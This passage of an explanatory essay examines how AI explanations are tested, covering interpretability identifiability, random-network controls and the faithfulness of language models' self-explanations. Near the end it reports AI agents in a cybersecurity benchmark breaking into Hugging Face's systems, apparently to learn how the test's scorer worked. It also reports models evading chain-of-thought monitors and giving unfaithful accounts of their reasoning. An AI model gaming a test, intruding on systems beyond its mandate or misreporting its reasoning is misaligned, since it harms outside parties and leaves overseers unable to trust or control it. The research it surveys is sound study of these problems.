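The gradient's score of 0.98 on the table of numbers needs a similar caveat. That test defined a feature's true importance as how far the output falls when the feature drops by a hundredth of its range. This is nearly the definition of a gradient, so the test almost guaranteed the gradient a high score. Several of the other methods compare each feature with a value of zero, which is usually a much larger change. As Yeh and colleagues found with infidelity, which method scores best depends largely on the changes the tester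 chooses.

The comparison also lacks a trivial explainer for the table, but the published formula is enough to estimate how one would score. The three features have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so when their values are equal, their true shares of the importance are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An explainer that always gave each feature a third of the credit would overlap with those shares by 1/3 + 2/7 + 1/7, or about 0.76. Its average score over evenly spread inputs would be roughly 0.7, provided the network had learned the formula well. That is higher than the scores of LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which look respectable without this comparison.

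Researchers can avoid doubts about what a model has learned by building it themselves. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies pairs of datasets and models with known attributions. These attributions still depend on the choice of baseline input, because they measure each feature's contribution relative to that baseline, just as the reasons for refusing an applicant depend on the reference applicant used for comparison.

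*WOMBAT* (2026) does something similar for models that look for a chemical pattern in a molecule. The correct answer is known, so any departure from it has to be the explainer's mistake. Perfect scores were rare, and only integrated gradients, in one configuration, achieved them with some consistency. Even integrated gradients made errors, such as giving more importance in one molecule to a carbon atom outside the pattern than to an amino group.

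The explainers did better on molecules that lacked the pattern, where all but one behaved ideally. The exception was PGExplainer, which learns how to explain from examples and had learned a shortcut that failed on a small class of unusual molecules. A bank's explainer could likewise work for most applicants but fail for a few unusual ones, and an average score would hide those failures.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to a bank's model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want people to use artificial tests alongside tests on real applications. Clark and colleagues mention that a benchmark could lead someone to reject a method that is good enough for its purpose. But if an explainer makes mistakes on a model simple enough for a researcher to write down, a bank needs some evidence that the explainer works on a complicated model before relying on it there.

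### An explanation in words

Readers of a heatmap have to decide for themselves what claim it supports. Schirris and colleagues compare a heatmap to an early microscope image of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A nineteenth-century viewer could see a striped, bean-shaped object but could not tell from the image what the object did. They therefore call a heatmap a measurement, and define an explanation as a hypothesis, in ordinary language, about what the model does. The hypothesis has to predict the model's output on the kind of inputs it is meant to cover.

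Their example is a model that seems to tell cows from camels but fails on new photographs. It turns out to distinguish meadows from deserts. This explanation meets their three criteria for a good one:

- **People can criticise it.** Anyone can show the model a camel in a meadow.
- **It is hard to vary.** Replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would ruin its predictions.
- **It does not rest on authority.** It is equally good whether a professor or a student proposes it.

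A bank that defended its refusal by naming the famous statistician who built its model would fail the third criterion.

Their own test case was the colorectal cancer model. When they slid the patch across an image, the score rose with fat among tumour cells, as the explanation predicted. It also rose with healthy glands and lymphocytes (immune cells), which contradicted the explanation. In the published example with fat, the score went from 6 to 11. They found the effect of fat highly consistent and that of lymphocytes mixed.

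Every patch shows real tissue, so the input is realistic. But the patch has a fixed size, so it loses tissue on one side as it gains tissue on the other, and the lost tissue could have caused the change in score. Schirris and colleagues checked the GradCAM maps, which highlighted the glands and the lymphocytes. That supports their interpretation, though GradCAM's success in the randomisation test shows only that its maps depend on the model, not that they are correct.

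The finding about glands could matter for slides with very little tumour. The full model gives some patches more weight than others and normally filters out healthy glands, but in these slides the glands might raise the patient's risk score.

In the larger test, GPT-4o predicted each patch's score from its own description of the patch and an explanation. It could answer high, medium-high, medium-low or low, and the researchers reduced these answers to high or low. With two possible answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of high patches that GPT-4o called high and the share of low patches that it called low. An AUROC of 0.62 therefore means GPT-4o was right about 62% of the time, counting both groups equally.

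The explanations say most about tissue with very high or very low scores, so Schirris and colleagues expected better predictions for those patches. They repeated the calculation after removing patches close to the middle:

| Explanation | All 132 patches | 81 clearer patches | 29 extreme patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (cows and camels) | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Reversed simple explanation | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
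| Simple (tumour raises, lymphocytes lower) | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Detailed explanation | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

The simple explanation does capture something about how the model scores extreme patches. The best evidence is the contrast between this explanation and its reverse, which widens from 0.62 against 0.38 to 0.77 against 0.11. GPT-4o probably used the explanation, and not just what it already knew about tumours being dangerous, because it made wrong predictions when given the reversed version.

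The evidence is weaker on all 132 patches, where the simple explanation beats the irrelevant one by only 0.07 and the margins of error overlap slightly. Only about eight of the 29 extreme patches have low scores, so a different answer on one of those eight would move the AUROC by about 0.06, which makes the difference between 0.79 and 0.77 meaningless.

The researchers also picked the 132 patches by hand, so the scores may not hold for patches chosen at random. The patches came from only 15 slides, and patches from one slide tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 132 independent cases would. The experiment covers one cancer model, so it does not show how well explanations of other models would do.

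A poor score cannot refute an explanation by itself, because GPT-4o may have misread the tissue. A good score is harder to attribute to GPT-4o itself, as long as the control explanations score poorly.

The detailed and simple explanations tied, which fits poorly with the researchers' own criteria. They had called the detailed explanation hard to vary, but in their test someone could replace it with two short sentences about tumours and lymphocytes and predict the model's output just as well. Until a finer test shows that the added details help, the experiment supports both explanations equally.

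An auditor could test a bank's explanation of its model in the same way. He would ask three groups of people to predict the model's decisions on other applications. The first group would get the bank's explanation, the second a reversed version, and the third only the statement "late payments are bad". If the third group did as well as the first, he would have no evidence that the rest of the bank's explanation was true.

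## If an explanation of a network's inner workings passes its tests, is it correct?

Suppose the vendor of the bank's credit network says that one group of units detects late payments and raises the estimated risk. To check this, an auditor has to look at the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an application.

He could use a probe, a small model that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether the applicant has late payments. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. He could also intervene, for instance by setting a unit to zero during a run and recording how the output changes.

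A circuit is a part of the network that supposedly does a particular job. Researchers usually test it by switching off everything else and checking that the output stays the same. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

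The vendor's explanation could pass any of these tests and still be wrong, because a rival explanation might pass too. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence.

### Two circuits that make the same decision

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example that can be adapted into a credit model. The model's only input is whether the applicant has late payments. Two internal units, A and B, each switch on if she has any, and the model refuses her if either is on. An explanation names a circuit, the units that matter, and treats the others as permanently off.

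| Circuit | Late payments | No late payments | No late payments, tester switches A on | No late payments, tester switches B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole model) | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| A only | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| B only | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Neither | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

In the first two columns of decisions, three circuits match the model perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the circuit with both units, the only one that describes the model completely. It gives no reason to choose between the other two, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

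The last two columns show the results of interchange interventions, in which the tester copies a unit's value from one run into another, here from an applicant with late payments to one with a clean record. When this switches on A, the model refuses the applicant with the clean record, but the circuit with only B predicts approval, so that circuit is refuted. Switching on B refutes the circuit with only A in the same way.

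Switching units *off* one at a time would have misled the tester, because neither A nor B would have seemed to matter. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each is sufficient alone. In this example the tester knew which interventions would tell the circuits apart. *Dead Salmons* describes finding such interventions in a large network as an unsolved problem, because a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts.

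### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They then counted the explanations that fit the network. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same output for every pair of inputs.

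The network had two hidden layers of three units each, few enough to try every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the units' activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

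They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

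These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, so they counted a circuit and a larger one containing it as two. They also counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But the perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because a vendor could have tested either one alone and reported complete success.

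The problem got worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope for models that have to do many things, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

Nobody can repeat the full count on a large model. The researchers came closest with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where they found 3,209 working circuits in the small final part alone. They concede that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

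### The dead salmon

*Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations, but it had tested many regions without correcting for their number. Testing 10,000 regions of pure noise at the usual 5% threshold would make about 500 look significant.

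The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a null model. Its example is BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several of these correlations passed the 5% threshold. A probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

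They left out the correction for multiple tests on purpose, and they do not expect the correlations to survive one. The exhibit therefore shows only the easiest kind of error to fix. The paper distinguishes four kinds, which might look like this in an audit of the credit network:

- **Estimation error.** The auditor would have got a different result with another sample of applications or another random seed.
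- **Misspecification.** He considers only explanations in which each entry has a separate effect, but the network relies on combinations, so none of his explanations fits well.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** He shows that a probe can read late payments from the activations, but reports that the network uses them.

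Ordinary statistics can deal with the first, and comparisons with null models can catch much of the last. *Dead Salmons* describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four, because more data and better error bars do not remove it.

It can arise in two ways. The main problem for methods that only predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, is underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the same data. Researchers using these methods need to restrict which explanations they allow. For methods that intervene, the problem is mainly overdetermination, as with units A and B, and researchers need to use a wider range of interventions.

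To make such choices explicit, the paper defines the loss of an explanation *e* as

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)]

where *q* is a question drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher also has to state which explanations are allowed. The task is identifiable if exactly one of them has the lowest loss, apart from differences that people have agreed to ignore. In the credit example, if the only question is what the model decides, three circuits have a loss of zero. If the researcher adds questions about switching A and B on, only one does. When some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions can never help to single it out, so a vendor can't get a unique explanation by asking less.

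### Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

Random weights exposed some saliency maps that did not depend on what a model had learned, and the same control works for internal mechanisms. *Dead Salmons* proposes running the whole analysis on the real network and on *B* randomised copies, then calculating

*p* = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

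With 100 copies, the smallest possible *p* is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers first tried this on probes for sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still preserves a good deal of information about which words a review contains, and a probe can predict sentiment from words like "dreadful". The probes' success is therefore poor evidence that BERT computed the sentiment, though BERT may still have learned something about it.

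For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers scored higher than the random copies. For the locations of places, the trained network did better than a copy that kept its learned word vectors but had randomised later layers. A probe could already recover much of a place's latitude and longitude from the word vectors, with an *R*² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better, and by the end the difference was far too large to be chance. Because the word vectors are learned, this null model tests only whether the later layers add anything.

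Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied a similar control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of randomised versions of those models. A language model then described what seemed to activate each feature. To score each description, they gave a language model texts with certain words marked and asked it which markings were right for that feature.

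In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest, the random networks scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also tried a control in which a word's vector was new random noise each time the word appeared, and its scores stayed near chance. So the method seems to pick up structure in the text, which random layers preserve.

Some of the descriptions of random networks are probably true. If a feature responds only to the word "late", a description that mentions this word is correct, but it does not describe anything the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues did find that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, whereas features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. They conclude that high average scores do not prove that autoencoders find something in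 trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing there.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They froze either the directions that represent its features or the patterns that activate them, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of whether editing features changes the model's output as intended, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

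In one version, the directions could move but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This leaves a lot of room for learning, so that version's success is less of a problem than it sounds.

A separate experiment avoids this doubt because the correct features were known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the activations reasonably well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An auditor who judged the autoencoders by reconstruction would have missed their failure to recover most of the features.

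In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier papers. The synthetic circuits, built into a model by hand, met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

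### When the translation does the work

To explain a network as an algorithm, researchers must specify which pattern of activations stands for which of the algorithm's variables. They call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. Most researchers allow only linear translations between activations and variables, but the definition does not require this.

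Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, *any* algorithm for a task can pass as an explanation of *any* network that solves the task. The proof covers interventions that copy in values from other inputs, the kind that researchers normally use. It assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
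- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer could, with the right activations, lead to any of the outputs;
- the network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. Because the network retains all the information and can produce any output, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do and then find activations that make the network do it.

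Their experiments went further than the theorem, since some of the networks could not do the task. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the model had to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a powerful non-linear translation, it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These models could not identify Juana, but a vendor could have presented the result as a perfect explanation of how they do so.

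With a linear translation, the score was nearly perfect only once the largest model was fully trained, and it rose roughly as the model's ability did. The linear test is therefore much more informative, but it may miss real mechanisms, because there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

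The theorem proves that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In the experiments, translations did work on examples held back from training. But in a second task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear translation. The researchers suspect that the translation was too small for that algorithm. If so, some false explanations currently fail the tests only because of practical limits, and would pass with more computing power.

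### Which methods make claims that could fail?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

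Attention here means explaining an output by how strongly the model weighted each part of the text. A concept bottleneck model must predict concepts chosen by experts before it gives its answer. The paper rates only the concept bottleneck model's claims as clearly falsifiable, and none of the four meets all three standards.

The paper's main objection to sparse autoencoders is that their features do not behave like stable components. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, or have different effects on similar inputs. In one case, researchers used chat-format text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

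The paper rates probing as reproducible, but a probe that consistently finds sentiment in BERT would find it just as consistently in copies of BERT with random weights.

An imaginary translation model illustrates how a claim about a single unit could be refuted. The model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that makes the model choose the masculine form might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or it might detect men, which would not. To distinguish the two, a test has to go beyond sentences like those in the training data. It could use a sentence about a female doctor, for which the unit should switch on if it detects doctors and stay off if it detects men.

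### What successful interventions prove

Some explanations have led to changes that worked. *Rigorous Interpretation* describes a concept bottleneck model that assessed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays and performed significantly better after experts corrected its intermediate predictions. It also describes Sieve, a set of autoencoders for programming tasks. Sieve's developers adjusted features related to regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which improved a language model's performance on tasks involving them.

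These successes are evidence, since each intervention could have failed. But the X-ray model depends on the experts' concepts because its developers built it that way, so we can infer little from its success about networks that nobody designed to be explained. Sieve worked on an ordinary language model, but this does not show that the features are the model's own units of computation. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with random parts edited a model's output just as well.

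Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field more broadly. He disputes the claim that good models are bound to be too complex to understand. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. He also answers the claim that interpretability has improved nothing by listing cases in which it did. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was the best of its time. Later, the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, led to better designs for another type of model.

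Potts is less confident about safety, where he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. People noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that it had become extremely sycophantic, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

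His examples show that studying a network's insides can be useful, but he does not discuss whether the resulting explanations are unique. Some researchers think they don't need to be. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over a method that searches a network for an algorithm's variables. Critics objected that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

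This is a reasonable reply if the explanation supports the use someone makes of it. In the example with units A and B, someone who only wants to predict decisions can use either small circuit. But suppose the input is the applicant's sex instead of her late payments, and the vendor promises a regulator to remove its influence by deleting the unit responsible. If he believes the circuit with only A and deletes A, the model will make the same decisions as before. The regulator can catch this mistake without knowing which circuit is right, by changing the sex on a few applications and seeing whether the decisions change. *Dead Salmons*, which shares the pragmatic view, adds that a test of usefulness also needs a null model.

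## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning be refuted?

If the bank uses a language model to decide on applications, it can simply ask the model why it refused someone. Suppose the model replies, "I refused because her three late payments outweigh her steady income." If the bank passes this on to the applicant, it could mean any of three things by it:

- a transcript: these words record the steps by which the model reached its answer
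- a causal claim: the late payments decided the answer, whatever the steps were
- a justification: late payments like hers are a good reason to refuse someone

Facts about the world can refute the justification, for instance if she has no late payments, but no fact about the model can. The justification would be just as good if the model had decided by her postcode, or if the bank had tossed a coin. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that he could find the case on Westlaw, a legal database. He could have refuted this by searching Westlaw, but not by studying ChatGPT's weights.

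The claim that the late payments caused the model's output is about the model's behaviour, so an auditor can refute it by running the model again without them and getting the same output.

The transcript claim is false if the bank means it literally, because a network computes with numbers, not sentences. A weaker version makes sense for a chain of thought. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time and computes each one from all the text so far, so any reasoning it writes before its answer is part of the input that produces the answer. An explanation it writes afterwards cannot have influenced the answer.

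Sarkar argues that a language model's explanations of its own output are not really explanations. When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and produces more text, without examining the weights or activations that produced the first output. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. He accepts it as a justification, which may still help people think critically about an answer. His argument depends on the model having no access to information about how it reached its answer, and experiments can provide some evidence on whether that is true.

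### Planting a cue

A tester can find out whether a model's account leaves out a deciding factor by adding that factor himself. He first gives the model a loan application that shows late payments and records its answer. He then gives it the same application with a cue toward a particular answer, such as a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model switches from approval to refusal, he checks whether its account mentions the note. If the account mentions only the late payments, it leaves out the only difference between the two applications.

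Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Researchers at Anthropic later tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and stated their result in the title of their study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of reasoning models, describes an earlier comparison in which three of them (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that comparison used only cues that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, and a model that is more faithful than its predecessors can still often fail to mention the cue.

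*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) scores the test using only the questions on which the model switched to the answer in the hint. A second language model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint, because a keyword search can be misleading. The researchers used three fairly small models, two from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family.

The scores need a control because language models often choose their words partly at random. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 applications with the note added, and 100 switch from approval to refusal. He then repeats the original run without the note, and 20 switch anyway. About 20 of the 100 switches may therefore be unrelated to the note, and the account is right to omit it in those cases. A perfectly faithful model would then mention the note in only about 80% of the switches.

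It is also unclear what the model's failure to mention the note refutes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* states in its subtitle that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Perhaps the applicant was a borderline case, and the model weighed her late payments before the note decided the outcome. Its account would then be true but incomplete. The planted note refutes the claim that only her record mattered, but not the claim that her late payments played a part.

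In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise the more practical objection that newer models are less likely to follow the cues, which leaves the test fewer cases to measure. If the note changed only four decisions in 1,000, the tester could learn about the model's honesty in those four cases and almost nothing about the other 996. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for faithful reasoning.

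A model that ignores planted cues may still give unfaithful accounts of ordinary decisions. *Lie to Me* cites work that found that chains of thought were often unfaithful even without planted cues.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on misleading the model. If an explanation correctly identifies what the model bases its decisions on, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their test has four steps:

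1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the answer, and predicts what the original model will say about the other patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
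4. The original model answers the question about the other patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

They call the result the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean the predictor was always right with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean they made its predictions less accurate.

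The second question has to be close to the first, or the test measures something else. In one example, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not cover. Taking the second question from real data also avoids unrealistic combinations of features.

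Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets covering illnesses, incomes, employees who might quit, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

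The NSG differed widely between datasets, at 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help or were misleading. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

Human readers may also benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

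Between about 5% and 15% of self-explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

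This appears to refute the causal claim, since a model following a principle of not acting should give the same answer both times. But each model answered each question only once, so GPT-5.2 might have changed its answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance less likely. Running each version twenty times would show whether the change was due to chance.

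To see how much randomness mattered overall, the researchers asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the best NSG a predictor could get by always naming the model's most common answer. This was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%, and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it, whose explanations achieved 34.9%. Randomness therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. This would still be a problem for a bank, because those are the facts a refusal letter is about.

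### Does the model know something that an outsider doesn't?

A plausible explanation might help the predictors whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
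|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from a model having access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which are not reasoning models, had an advantage too.

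The table also shows that explanations from models that took no part in the decision provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of self-explanations. The outside explanations can still be true, since different models may decide on similar grounds. But because they did nearly as well, a good score is weak evidence that a model is reporting what happened inside it.

Even the remaining advantage can be explained without introspection, because two runs of one model share the same habits. A model that weighs late payments heavily when it reads applications may also mention them often when it explains decisions. Its account would then be true of its behaviour, although Sarkar would be right that it does not come from inspecting the earlier computation. Someone could investigate this by asking a fresh copy of the model to explain the answer without telling it that the answer was its own.

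### Editing the reasoning

With a chain of thought, a tester can change the text before the model gives its answer. *Lie to Me* describes an early study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. Suppose the bank's model writes, "She has three late payments. The bank accepts no more than two. I should refuse." The tester could make the same three kinds of edit:

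| Edit | Result that counts against the text as a transcript | Another possible reason for that result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everything after the first sentence | The model still refuses | It can carry out the remaining steps without writing them down |
| Change "three" to "one" | The model still refuses | It noticed the mistake by rereading the application |
| Reword the text but keep its meaning | The model now approves | Its answers vary from run to run |

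The tester can rule out some of these alternatives by repeating each run to measure how much the answers vary, and by checking whether the model later corrects the planted mistake in writing. But a result for one kind of application might not hold for another. *Lie to Me* reports that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the chain of reasoning is built.

A model can also pass the editing test and fail the planted-cue test. Suppose the branch manager's note leads the model to write a harsh assessment of the late payments, and the model then refuses the application because of that assessment. If the tester softens the assessment, the answer changes, so the text did influence the decision. But the applicant who reads the assessment will not learn that the note prompted it.

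### Faithful, or only self-consistent?

One criticism is that many of these tests measure self-consistency instead of faithfulness, because they compare some of the model's outputs with others. Mayne and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Parcalabescu and Frank to compare the features that matter to a model's answer with those that matter to its explanation. The proposal assumes that the two sets of features will match if the explanation is faithful. But late payments could matter to both a model's decision and its explanation even if the model processes them quite differently each time.

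The criticism is correct for the transcript claim, because different steps can lead to the same outputs. But the causal claim is about behaviour. If the bank says the model would have approved the applicant without her late payments, agreement with the model's decisions is what makes that statement true.

The tester has to ask the original and changed questions in separate runs. If the model's earlier explanation is included with the changed question, the model may give an answer that matches it, and the consistency will be an effect of the test setup.

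None of these tests shows whether a model's account is faithful when misreporting would benefit the model. Mayne and colleagues call the relationship between faithfulness in harmless and adversarial settings an important unanswered question. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chains of thought, though it based this largely on tests that instructed the models to do so.

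### A motive inferred from reasoning records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, where they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. They concluded that the attack seemed primarily motivated by finding out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys. This is a causal claim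 about what led the agents to join in.

Some of the evidence comes from the agents' own words. METR had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. At least 86 transcripts therefore showed both, so these counts hardly favour either motive. When Sol had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records for reasons other than copying a solution.

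The agents' circumstances are better evidence that they wanted to learn about the scorer rather than get answers. They already knew how to produce the code that counts as proof of success in the test, so they did not need to steal it. But they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in an unintended way. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, which would mean it had no legitimate solution.

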